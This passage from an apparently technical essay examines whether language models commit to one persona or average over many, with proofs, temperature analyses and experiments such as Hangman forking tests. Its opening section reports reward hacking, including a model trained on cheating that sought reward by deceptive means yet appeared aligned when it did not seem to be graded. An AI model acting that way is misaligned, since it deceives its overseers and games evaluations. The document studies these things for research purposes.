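A defender of the persona view could reply that the pretraining texts contain plenty of people who please whoever is grading them, such as students who write what the examiner wants to read. But a trait can also spread without any such character. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success.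 Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. The covariance is 0.05 and average success is 0.5, so selection raises the trait's share by 0.10, from 50% to 60%. This can happen even if mentioning the grader caused none of the successes. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates of this kind closely tracked the changes in real language models during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. In both frameworks, selection acts on individual traits, so a model could keep the Assistant's manners and acquire a habit that no character with those manners would have.

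Jan Betley proposes a compromise in *RL creates split personas* (2026). Training on a task that rewards cheating teaches two lessons, that cheating is fine and that cheating is fine in situations like this one. Other training tasks cancel much of the general lesson, but part of the conditional one remains. The model ends up with whichever persona earns the most reward in each context. Betley contrasts this with a single persona that works out what each grader wants. He doubts that a model trained to answer in one token whenever the prompt contains "banana" would be imagining a grader who likes such answers. He concedes that his account does not easily explain why models mention graders more as training goes on. He suggests, with about 30% confidence, that "the grader would want this" has become an all-purpose excuse.

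One of the researchers behind the o3 experiments replied that reward-seeking always depends on the context. He was also unsure what the persona selection model would have predicted differently in advance, which is a serious weakness in a theory that can be made to fit almost any behavior afterwards by choosing a suitable character. The results in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quoted in the discussion of *RL creates split personas*, are consistent with a split. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained on many kinds of cheating sought reward even by harmful or deceptive means, but appeared aligned when nothing suggested it was being graded or when the aligned action was also the rewarded one.

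A split by context would still allow one persona per conversation. Another commenter doubted this and suggested that the cheating persona grows stronger as a difficult task continues. In his informal experience, models often answer very honestly when asked, in the middle of cheating, whether they are doing what they should be doing.

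## When sampling and averaging produce the same text

If a model that picks one character and a model that averages over many start from the same hypotheses with the same probabilities, they are equally likely to produce any given text at a temperature of one. The proof needs only Bayes' rule and the chain rule, by which the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

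### The proof

Here xₜ is the t-th generated token and sₜ is the text up to and including it, so s₀ is the prompt alone. The probabilities p(h) are already conditioned on the prompt.

One-draw sampling picks a hypothesis h with probability p(h) and lets it write everything. By the chain rule, h produces a given text of n tokens with probability

p(sₙ | h) = p(x₁ | h, s₀) × p(x₂ | h, s₁) × … × p(xₙ | h, sₙ₋₁)

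Any of the hypotheses might have produced the text, so its total probability is

P(sₙ) = Σₕ p(h) p(sₙ | h)

Averaging draws each token from the posterior predictive, Σₕ p(h | sₜ₋₁) p(xₜ | h, sₜ₋₁). By Bayes' rule, the posterior p(h | sₜ₋₁) equals p(h) p(sₜ₋₁ | h) / P(sₜ₋₁). After this substitution, the formula contains the product p(sₜ₋₁ | h) p(xₜ | h, sₜ₋₁), which is simply p(sₜ | h). The forecast for the token is therefore

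Σₕ p(h) p(sₜ | h) / P(sₜ₋₁) = P(sₜ) / P(sₜ₋₁)

Multiplying these ratios over all n tokens gives the probability of the whole text under averaging. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves P(sₙ) / P(s₀). Since the prompt is given, P(s₀) is one, so the product is P(sₙ), which is also the probability of the text under one-draw sampling.

Drawing a new hypothesis from the updated posterior before every token, and using it for that token only, also gives this result. The chance that the next token is x is again the posterior predictive, because it is the sum over all hypotheses of the chance of drawing each one times the chance of x under that hypothesis.

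The proof holds even if tokens depend on each other, and the hypotheses can be about anything, but the averaging model must be able to see everything it has written. Harold Kuhn proved a related result for games in 1953. He showed that a player who picks a complete plan at random before the game can achieve the same odds by randomizing at each move, provided that the player remembers all earlier moves and information. A language model can lose this memory when a conversation grows longer than the text it can read at once. In the example of the careful and careless characters, an averaging model that could see none of its earlier answers would forecast 0.78 for every question and so behave like the blended persona.

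### Two answers

In that example, one-draw sampling gives two correct answers in a row with probability 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.666. Averaging gives a correct first answer with probability 0.78 and, if the first is correct, a correct second with probability 0.854, so the product is again 0.666. The blended persona gives two correct answers with probability 0.78² = 0.608.

| First two answers | One draw, averaging or redrawing | Blended persona |
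|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.666 | 0.608 |
| Correct, then wrong | 0.114 | 0.172 |
| Wrong, then correct | 0.114 | 0.172 |
| Both wrong | 0.106 | 0.048 |

The redrawing procedure uses a different character for the second answer than for the first in 21% of conversations. Readers could not discover this switching from the answers, however many conversations they collected. They could detect the blended persona fairly easily, because it would get both answers wrong in about 10 of 200 conversations, compared with about 21 for the other procedures.

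*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) gives a more extreme case of the difference between a blend and a mixture. One forecaster believes that each toss of a coin has an independent 2/3 chance of landing heads. Another believes there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on any single toss, so their beliefs can be told apart only by their forecasts for sequences of tosses. For ten tails in a row, the first forecaster's probability is 1 in 59,049 and the second's is 1 in 3.

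Looking at whole sequences does not distinguish one-draw sampling from averaging, because the proof that the two are equivalent covers whole sequences. We therefore cannot tell from ordinary samples at temperature one which of the two a model is doing. For example, a chatbot that is still a patient tutor after twenty messages is equally consistent with both.

The same is true of formulas that appear to describe a draw. *R$^2$A* (2026), which builds on the persona selection model, writes the probability of a model's output as an integral over persona states, weighting the output's probability given each state by the probability that the state is selected. This could describe a model that first selects a persona and then acts it out. It is also P(sₙ) with an integral in place of the sum, so it describes averaging just as well.

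Some systems do make a random draw. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025) describes a program that imitates the responses of a population. The program draws a persona and an example response at random, puts both in the prompt, and has a language model write the answer. The paper justifies this by noting that its mixture model can be written equivalently as a sequence of draws. The program commits to one persona for each answer, but this would not be visible in the collected answers.

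### How a character can emerge without a draw

An urn example illustrates the equivalence. An urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same color, and repeats. Early draws change the odds of later ones, so one urn may settle near 90% white and another near 20%. The sequences of colors have exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias was first picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For instance, the probability of drawing two white balls in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the same as the probability of the coin giving two heads. Yet the urn has no hidden bias, since it contains only the two original balls and one more for each past draw.

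Bruno de Finetti proved the general version for *exchangeable* sequences, whose probability stays the same when their items are reordered. Any infinite exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as one produced by drawing a hidden parameter once and then using it to generate each item independently. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, apply this to networks that predict sequences. They conclude that generating a long exchangeable sequence item by item amounts to drawing the hidden parameter from the posterior, an observation they call tautological and credit to de Finetti.

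*Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) turns the same fact into a statistical method. A statistician with some data simulates the missing observations one at a time, adding each to the data before forecasting the next. The completed dataset gives one value of the unknown quantity. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of values, which is the ordinary Bayesian posterior if the forecasts come from a Bayesian model.

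An averaging model that answered thousands of questions in the running example would do the same. In 80% of conversations its share of correct answers would approach 90%, and in the others 30%. No conversation would settle at 78%. The model never picks a character, but the random draws of its tokens gradually have the same effect, which is why the difference between the two views can seem unreal.

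It also means that consistent text does not prove that the network represents characters at all. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that exchangeable answers, like draws from the urn, can be described in terms of hidden characters. It does not show whether anything inside the network corresponds to those characters. Andreas, for example, investigated that question by using a classifier to examine the network's internal state. Ye and Namkoong add that exchangeability is plausible only for larger units, such as separate documents or pairs of questions and answers, because reordering the words of a sentence usually ruins it.

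### Temperature and other sampling settings

The proof assumes that the program draws tokens with the probabilities the model gives them, so it covers only a temperature of one. If the network had already picked a character, a different temperature would change how that character answers but not the choice of character.

At temperature zero, the averaging model always answers correctly. The one-draw sampler picks the careful character in 80% of conversations and answers every question in them correctly. In the other 20%, it picks the careless character and gets every question wrong, because that character's most likely answer is wrong.

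A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The averaging model's first answer is then correct with probability 0.78² / (0.78² + 0.22²) = 0.926. For the one-draw sampler, the careful character's accuracy rises from 0.9 to 0.988 and the careless character's falls from 0.3 to 0.155. The average of these, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.821. The redrawing procedure gives the same probabilities as the one-draw sampler for the first answer but not for the second, so all three procedures can be told apart.

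| Temperature | Averaging: first two correct | One draw: first two correct | Redrawing: first two correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.666 |
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.785 | 0.759 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.738 |

The two methods differ because averaging adds up the characters' forecasts and then squares the sum, whereas one-draw sampling squares each forecast separately. At temperature one there is no squaring, so the difference disappears.

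Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove a similar result about possible continuations of a text. They call it a common misconception that lowering the temperature at each token is the same as sharpening the probabilities of whole texts. In their example, the two-letter text "ab" has a relative weight of 40, "ba" and "bb" have 25 each, and "aa" has zero. Sharpening by squaring the weights of whole texts favors starting with "a", by 1,600 to 1,250. Lowering the temperature instead squares the total weight for each first letter, which favors "b", by 2,500 to 1,600, even though "ab" is the most likely text.

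Sharpening whole texts would not make the two views agree again. Squaring the probabilities of all four two-answer texts in the table above gives the averaging model a 0.923 probability of two correct answers. Squaring separately for each drawn character gives the one-draw sampler a probability of 0.785. Sharpening whole texts is also difficult on real models. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that existing approximations do not sample accurately from the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of computation.

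Many applications discard improbable tokens before drawing, which also breaks the equivalence. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) describes several such rules as standard practice. If a program discards any answer with a probability below 0.25, the averaging model never gets the first question wrong, because it assigns a wrong answer a probability of only 0.22. The one-draw sampler still gets that question wrong in 14% of conversations, because the careless character's wrong answers are too likely to be discarded under this rule.

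Running the same prompt many times at temperature zero does not show whether an ordinary network settles on one character or averages over several. Apart from small numerical differences between runs, the network's computation is the same each time, because chance enters only when the program draws a token. A network that settled on a character while reading the prompt would therefore settle on the same one in every run, and its answers would not fall into two groups.

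Slight differences in wording could still act as a source of randomness, making the network careful after one version of a prompt and careless after another that carries the same information. It would then assign a correct first answer a probability of 0.9 or 0.3, but never 0.78. An experimenter could see this in the token probabilities, and pretraining would penalize it with the higher loss calculated earlier, 0.675 instead of 0.527.

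### Branches and borrowed text

A model can make a random private draw if it writes text that the user never sees. Many chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and applications often hide some or all of it. If the model happens to write in this hidden text that it will play a careless student, the choice affects every later answer, even though the visible conversation doesn't determine which character the model is playing. This is one-draw sampling from the user's perspective, but to someone who can read the hidden text, the model may still be averaging, with nearly all the probability now on one character.

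A forking test can detect such a draw. An experimenter stops the conversation after any draw but before the first answer, makes 100 copies that include the hidden text, and asks each copy the same question. If the model has drawn a character, all the copies share it, and about 90 answers are correct when the character is careful and about 30 when it is careless. If the model has made no draw, about 78 answers are correct each time the test is run, give or take about four.

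Two branches are enough in principle, if the experimenter repeats the test over many conversations. Both branches answer correctly with probability 0.666 if they share a character and 0.608 if they don't. The probabilities are the same for two successive answers, because two branches that share a character are related in the same way as two answers from one speaker. The gap narrows as visible evidence accumulates. After one correct answer, the chance that both branches get the next question right is 0.755 with a shared character and 0.729 without, so an early fork is more informative.

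A forking test can distinguish sampling from averaging only if each branch keeps the original draw. If the experimenter copies only the visible conversation, each branch makes its own draw from the posterior, and the results match averaging. Finding no shared character across branches therefore does not rule out a draw that the experimenter failed to copy.

The two procedures can also give different results when someone else supplies some of the text. Suppose an experimenter replaces the first answer with a wrong one. An averaging model uses this answer as evidence about the speaker, and its probability of a correct answer to the next question drops from 0.78 to 0.518. A sampler that drew its character beforehand and keeps it is unaffected, so its next answer is still correct in 78% of conversations.

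Users' messages can have a similar effect. After one correct answer, the odds are 12 to 1 in favor of the careful character. Suppose the user then complains about sloppy work, and the model has learned from its training texts that careless people receive such complaints three times as often as careful people. The odds fall to 4 to 1, and the forecast goes back from 0.854 to 0.78. An unfair complaint would not make a character drawn at the start less careful, unless sensitivity to complaints was part of that character. So the equivalence holds strictly for text that the model writes alone, or for conversations where the other party's words do not change the odds between the hypotheses.

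### The martingale property

The equivalence also has a consequence that experimenters can check without knowing what a model's hypotheses are. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, define the *martingale property* for a sequence of items z₁, z₂ and so on, such as the results of successive patients in a medical trial. After n items, the forecast for the next item must equal the forecast for any later one:

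p(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

A language model must generate the items in between before it reaches item n + k, so the right side is an average of the model's later forecasts over all the continuations it might sample. For the two sides to be equal, the model's forecast must stay the same on average when it conditions on its own sampled continuations. The name comes from probability theory, where a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

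If each hypothesis generates the items independently and in the same way, averaging gives the same forecast for the next question as for the tenth, when both forecasts are made from the same text. A character drawn once is equally accurate on both questions, so under one-draw sampling the forecast for either is Σₕ p(h | text) p(z | h). Averaging gives every sequence of answers the same probability as one-draw sampling, so its two forecasts must also be equal.

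In the example, the forecasts for the second question average 0.78 × 0.854 + 0.22 × 0.518 = 0.78, the same as the forecast for the first. The probability of the careful character also averages to its starting value, 0.78 × 0.923 + 0.22 × 0.364 = 0.80. Each sampled answer can change the forecast a lot in a particular conversation, but the changes cancel on average because the model has received no outside information.

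Falck and colleagues illustrate the point with a trial of a headache drug that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company could ask a language model to predict patient 51's result directly. Or it could first have the model invent results for other remaining patients, then predict patient 51's from the real and invented results. The second prediction, averaged over many sets of invented results, should match the first. If it doesn't, the model's forecast has changed merely because the model was given its own output, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

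A procedure that always follows the most likely hypothesis violates the property. In the example, its first forecast is 0.9, but its forecasts for the second question average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. A perfect averaging model can also appear to fail if the experimenter samples at the wrong temperature. If the program draws the first answer at a temperature of 0.5, it draws correct answers too often, and the model's ordinary forecast for the second question averages 0.829 instead of 0.78. The test therefore requires a temperature of one and items whose order carries no information.

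The test can show that a model's forecasts are not those of any Bayesian model for exchangeable data, and Falck and colleagues reported violations of the property in several language models. But passing the test would not prove that a model averages over characters. One-draw sampling also passes, and so does the blended persona, because its forecast is always 0.78.

### Small errors in long texts

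The proof applies to exact averaging, which a real network only approximates. Even an approximation that is very good on real text may not be good on text that the network generates. Greenblatt illustrates this in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* with a model altered to give a 1% probability at every step to a token that no real text contains.

Giving the extra token a probability of 0.01 at each step multiplies every genuine token's probability by 0.99, which raises the loss by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token. But the chance that a sampled text of 1,000 tokens never includes the extra token is only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so about 99.996% of such texts contain it.

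The small loss per token is misleading because the equivalence concerns whole texts, and errors add up over a text. A loss of 0.01 nats per token comes to about 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, so the altered model gives each genuine text of that length about 1/23,000 of the probability the original model gave it. Nearly all the missing probability goes to texts that no one would write.

In another of his examples, every document begins with 30 tokens that are a cryptographic hash of the next 30, which are random. A hash is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse, so the network can do no better than guess the random tokens uniformly. When it generates a document this way, the hash will almost never match the tokens that follow it. The network could check for a match after 60 tokens and, if the check failed, write anything from then on. Genuine documents always pass the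 check, so this behavior would not raise the training loss at all.

Greenblatt notes that these arguments apply only to imperfect models. A perfect predictor would generate texts with the same distribution as the training data, which in the second example would require reversing the hash. He also says that language models at temperature one often fall into repetitive loops, although he is not confident that the gap between prediction and generation is the cause.

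Measurements of entropy support the general worry. Entropy is the average of −log p over a model's own possible next tokens, and it is high when the model is unsure what it will write. For an ideal predictor, entropy on its own text equals loss on real text. In the example of the two characters, both fall from 0.527 nats on the first answer to 0.477 on the second, so an ideal averaging model becomes more certain as it writes.

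Real base models tend to do the opposite. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that entropy rose as GPT-2 and an older kind of network generated text. Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on open models from 2023 and 2024 with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued encyclopedia articles, stories and computer programs. Their loss on human text was steady or fell slightly from token to token, but their entropy on their own text kept growing. Larger models were clearly better only on code. For prose, the trend was so weak that Cao and colleagues estimated a tenfold reduction in the error could take ten billion times as much data.

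They suggest an explanation close to Greenblatt's example. Human language contains a huge number of rare words and ideas, and a good predictor has to give each of them some probability. Eventually the program draws one that appeared only once in the training data. The network then has to continue from a context that was rare in training, so its predictions become vaguer and the program draws more odd tokens.

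If a base model loses its character after 2,000 tokens, the cause may be accumulated error, so the loss alone would not show that the model had been averaging, or that it had drawn a character and dropped it. Falck and colleagues kept their sampled sequences short because errors accumulate. If a model departs from Bayesian behavior with probability p at each step, it does so at least once in m steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, the same formula as for Greenblatt's extra token. At 1% per step, the probability passes one half after 69 steps.

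Chatbots can write long, coherent answers partly because instruction tuning lowers their entropy. Cao and colleagues found that this lower entropy raises the loss on human text, much as discarding improbable tokens does, and that the largest tuned models now have too little entropy. If tuning sharpens each next-token distribution as a low temperature does, a chatbot sampled at a nominal temperature of one may already behave like the averaging model in the 0.5 row of the table and favor the majority character's answers more than one-draw sampling would.

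### What only experiments can settle

Sampling and averaging can in theory produce the same text, so ordinary transcripts cannot show whether a model has privately committed to one hypothesis. Evidence of a commitment can come instead from forking tests or from measurements of the network's internal state. Next-token probabilities might not reveal a commitment to something the model will not mention until much later, such as the object it has supposedly chosen in a guessing game.

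A network that averages over hypotheses without privately sampling one could still average inaccurately. It could give too much weight to the leading hypothesis or update too little on its own earlier answers. Either error would change how a character develops over a conversation.

The equivalence also applies only to the probabilities of texts. When a model's output is an action, such as choosing a treatment for a patient, acting on one sampled hypothesis can have very different consequences from weighing all the hypotheses. The model's choice also gives it no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

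## Experiments on whether a model privately settles on one answer

Guessing games are a good way to test whether a model privately settles on one answer, because the conversation leaves the answer open for many turns. Shanahan and colleagues use twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks what it was. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. A player who had settled on an object at the start would name the same one every time.

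Shanahan and colleagues give no counts, but anyone can try this in a chat application that lets users regenerate a reply. Regenerating is a forking test in which the branches split just before the model reveals its object. If the object differs between branches, they did not share a choice. Getting the same object every time is much weaker evidence of a shared choice, because only one object may fit the answers by then, and at temperature zero the reply never changes.

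### Where a model could keep a random choice

A human player keeps the object in memory, apart from the conversation, but a language model has no such separate store. Its weights stay the same throughout the conversation, and its internal activity at each token is a fixed function of the text up to that token. Programs usually save this activity to avoid recomputing it, but the text determines the saved values, apart from rounding differences.

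Only the drawn tokens are random, so a hidden choice can exist in two forms. The model can write it down, which Shanahan and colleagues note would be easy to arrange. The chatbot could record the object in a monologue the user never sees, or in code within the visible conversation. Otherwise, the network must be able to compute the choice from the text. It might always choose the same object after the same opening, or the object might depend on whether its reply happened to begin with "Okay" or "Got it". In the second case, the object would vary from game to game because the program draws those words at random, but all branches that copy the reply would have the same object.

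Pretraining gives a network little reason to compute a choice of object from the text. When two people play twenty questions, the wording of "Got it" carries almost no information about the object, so a network that relied on it would have a higher loss. This argument covers only what training favors, and experiments are needed to find out whether real models compute such a choice.

### Thinking of a number

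*Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with a simpler game. Every conversation began with the same text, in which the user asks the assistant to think of an integer between 1 and 10 and the assistant replies that it has. In 200 separate copies of this conversation, sampled at a temperature of 1, the researchers asked whether the number was 1. They then did the same for each number up to 10. If a player has a number in mind and answers honestly, the ten rates of "yes" sum to 1.

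| Model | Sum of the "yes" rates |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and five others | 0 |
| o1-mini, QwQ-32B | 0.005 |
| o4-mini | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.045 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

The test detects incoherent answers, but a sum near one does not show that a model has chosen a number. An ideal averaging model that assigns equal probability to all ten numbers would answer "yes" to each in 10% of the copies, and those rates also sum to one.

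The rates for individual numbers are more informative than their sum. A sum of 0.98 could come from a model that nearly always confirms seven, or from one that confirms every number about a tenth of the time. The researchers supplied the assistant's reply themselves, so no model could randomly pick a number before the copies split. If a model had computed a number from that fixed text, the number would have been the same in all 2,000 copies, and the rates would have been 100% for that number and zero for the other nine. When the models said "yes", they strongly favored seven, as people do.

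GPT-4o's result looks like a coincidence, because its sum changed when Huang and colleagues changed the range. The sum was 2.18 for the numbers up to 3, 2.03 up to 9, 0.08 up to 20 and zero up to 30. It would not vary this way for either an averaging model or a committed one.

The zeros are easier to explain. A model that answers "no" to all ten numbers either has not chosen one or is answering falsely. Huang and colleagues suggest that it estimates the chance that a guess is right, about 10%, and so answers "no". A well-calibrated model would still say "yes" in a tenth of the copies. But if post-training sharpens the probabilities as much as a temperature of 0.5 does, 10% falls to 1.2% and the sum falls to 0.12. If the model always gives the likelier answer, the sum is zero. The zeros are therefore compatible with a model that averages over the numbers and whose probabilities have been sharpened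 by training.

### Contradictions over a long game

Huang and colleagues also played a version of twenty questions with up to 250 questions. In each question, they asked how the imagined object compared with one of 60 familiar objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The familiar objects were ranked by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. They stopped a game when two answers contradicted each other. GPT-4o completed 27 of 200 games without a contradiction, and the smaller GPT-4o mini completed none. GPT-4o mini most often failed after 20 to 30 questions and GPT-4o after 30 to 40.

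They interpret this as a sign that the models had no object in mind and were checking each answer against a growing list of earlier ones. Their control experiment weakens that interpretation. When they named the object in every question, so that GPT-4o didn't need to remember a choice, it still contradicted itself in 158 of 200 games, down from 173. The lack of a chosen object can therefore explain only a small part of the failures. The contradictions are errors whether a model picks one object or averages over many, because no object is both heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat.

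A third test asked models to imagine four numbers and carry out steps such as duplicating, moving and discarding them. The steps guarantee that two particular numbers match at the end. Without written reasoning, most models gave matching numbers in under 6% of trials, and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, did so in 26%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials. But the assistant's earlier replies, including the claim to have numbers in mind, were scripted, so DeepSeek-R1 could have invented four numbers at the end and then worked through the steps in writing. Its success therefore does not show that it had any numbers in mind earlier.

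### Hangman and the simulated patient

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct forking test. In one task, the model chose a secret word and a simple program guessed letters. In a second task, the model played a patient with a secret medical condition, and the program played a trainee doctor asking about symptoms. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into six branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal the secret. In each of the other five, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. All five candidates fitted the conversation so far, and one was the answer from the first branch.

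A run counted as self-consistent if the model confirmed the secret it had revealed, denied the other four candidates, and had not already given the secret away. The researchers ran each condition 50 times at a temperature of 0.3. They tested two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and two of Qwen3, all of which write out reasoning before they answer. In the plain condition, they deleted this reasoning after every turn, as chat services commonly did. In another, they kept it in the model's input but hid it from the player.

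| Model | Hangman, plain | Hangman, reasoning kept | Patient, plain | Patient, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

The plain models did about as badly as an averaging model would. If the five candidates are the only words left and are equally likely, an ideal averaging model at a temperature of one confirms the revealed word with probability 0.2 and denies the other four with probability 0.8⁴, so it passes 8% of the time. At a temperature of 0.3, "no" becomes much more likely in every branch, so the model passes only about 1% of the time.

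The types of failure fit averaging less well. At the lower temperature, the ideal model would deny all five words in about 95% of runs. GPT-OSS 20B did usually deny every candidate, particularly when it played the patient. But GPT-OSS 120B mostly failed at Hangman by confirming several words at once, which a coherent average would rarely produce, and it still did so when the researchers split the conversation after two, six or eight turns instead. In other runs, models denied the word they had revealed and confirmed another. As the patient, Qwen3 32B often told the trainee its condition, which probably explains why keeping its reasoning helped so little in that task.

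A short private note worked about as well as the full reasoning. In the best version, a separate call to the model rewrote the note after each turn, and the four models scored between 76% and 100% on Hangman. The notes were typically under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning. Commercial memory systems such as Mem0 did not help with Hangman, scoring between 0% and 14%. These systems store and retrieve what the participants have said to each other, which did not include the secret word.

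On November 25, 2025, Baldelli and colleagues also tried Hangman on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Gemini 3 displayed summaries of its reasoning, and the summary for the first turn gave the secret word as "GALAXY". When the player asked about the letter A, the next summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered that there was no A. The player saw nothing wrong because both words fit the six blanks. Gemini was in effect following the redrawing procedure. When challenged, it offered to print a hash of its word at the start of a new game. The player could use the hash to detect a change of word, but the model could not recover the word from the hash, so it would still need to write the word down somewhere.

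### Does the theorem rule out a fixed secret?

Baldelli and colleagues also argue that the plain models could not have succeeded, whatever their size. Their theorem concerns an agent that sees only the public conversation:

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the user's message at turn t, Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation before it, and π gives the probabilities from which the agent draws its reply yₜ. The game's rules determine the correct reply R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ) for each possible secret s.

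The theorem is that no such agent can guarantee two properties together. *Hidden-state consistency* means that every reply is correct for one fixed secret. *Public underdetermination* means that at least one other secret also fits the conversation until the rules leave only one.

For the proof, suppose that "apple" and "angle" both fit the conversation and the player asks whether the word contains a P. The correct reply is yes if the word is "apple" and no if it is "angle". The agent sees the same conversation in both cases, so it replies with the same probabilities and cannot be certain to answer correctly in both.

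An agent that always picks "apple" is a counterexample. Its replies depend only on the public conversation, because the word is built into the agent. Every reply is correct for "apple", so the agent is consistent. Other words, such as "angle", also fit the conversation until the player's guesses exclude them, so until then the conversation does not determine the secret. The proof fails here because it requires a game in which the secret is "angle", and this agent never plays such a game.

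The theorem becomes correct if we also assume that the secret can differ between two games with identical public text. It then amounts to the argument from deterministic computation, which is that an agent without private text cannot keep a secret that it drew independently of the public text. The agent can still keep a secret that it computes from that text, such as a word picked from a list based on how the player phrased the invitation. Anyone who knew the list and the method could work out the word, but an ordinary player could not.

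A second weakness of the definition of consistency is that an ideal averaging model also satisfies it in any single game, because some word always fits all the replies. The model fails only when someone compares branches of the game, so the forking test provides better evidence than the definition alone.

Some models do have a fixed secret. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes Taboo models, each trained to hold one secret word and give hints about it, and tests them by asking for a hint to a word that the prompt does not contain. The word is in the network's weights, so it is available in every branch of a conversation.

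Ordinary models also favor particular words. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret word, GPT-OSS 120B most often gave "planet", GPT-OSS 20B "python", Qwen3 32B "elephant" and Qwen3 235B "apple". The researchers note that a fixed prompt would always produce the same secret at temperature zero. A model could have passed the forking test by giving its most common word in every branch, so the plain models' failure is an empirical finding and was not logically inevitable.

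### What reasoning models keep between turns

The plain condition reproduces an arrangement that AI companies have been moving away from, in which the system discards a model's reasoning at the end of each turn. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the period of GPT-5.5, describes this arrangement, in which the system still keeps the reasoning while the model is calling tools within a turn. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists "persisted reasoning" among the features that GPT-6 shares with GPT-5.6. According to Google's *Thought Signatures*, models from Gemini 3.5 Flash onward use their reasoning from all previous turns if the developer's program sends it back in encrypted form.

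According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, later versions of each, and the Fable and Mythos models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default. Older versions of Opus and Sonnet, including Sonnet 4.5, keep only the current turn's reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 is the version of Claude that Baldelli and colleagues tried. It replied that its word contained an A and later that it had no word.

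A current model can therefore actually commit to a word in Hangman. If it writes "planet" in its reasoning on the first turn and the system keeps that text, every later answer can depend on that word, which from the player's point of view is one-draw sampling.

The commitment still depends on two things. First, the model has to write the word down, and many models now decide whether a request needs reasoning. In the November 2025 test, GPT-5.1 showed no reasoning before saying that it was thinking of a word. Second, the reasoning has to remain available. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a model can read the reasoning of only some other models. If an application moves a conversation from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the system leaves out Fable's reasoning, so Opus would have to make up a word that fits the board. If the conversation then returns to Fable, the original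 word becomes available again and may contradict what Opus said.

These rules also make a better forking test possible. Anthropic lets developers continue the same conversation with different questions and, outside tool use, leave out all the earlier reasoning. An experimenter could play one game, split it into branches, and keep the reasoning in only half of them. If only the branches with the reasoning agree on a word, the commitment was in the written reasoning. If all the branches agree, the network can also compute the word from the visible text.

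### Plans that form before the words

If a model makes a choice without writing it down, the choice should leave traces in its internal activity. Researchers have looked for such traces in rhyming verse, because to end a line well, a poet has to think of the rhyme before writing the words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes this way, and several groups looked for the same behavior in open models during 2026.

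*What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, the network represents the rhyme before writing the line. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words leading up to the rhyme. The paper reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the rhyme from the network's activity. The probes predicted the rhyme well at the line break, before the model began the next line, and clearly better there than during the line. Only larger models had this information at the line break. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it.

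Researchers have to change the information to find out whether a network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) did this with Qwen3 models by activating features for a different rhyme. In the models with 8 billion to 14 billion parameters, the line then often ended in the new rhyme, and the words before it changed too. But when the model was given those changed words without the intervention, it returned to the original rhyme almost 60% of the time, so the changed words did little to make the new rhyme more likely. The study had selected examples in which the model rhymed successfully, which inflates that figure.

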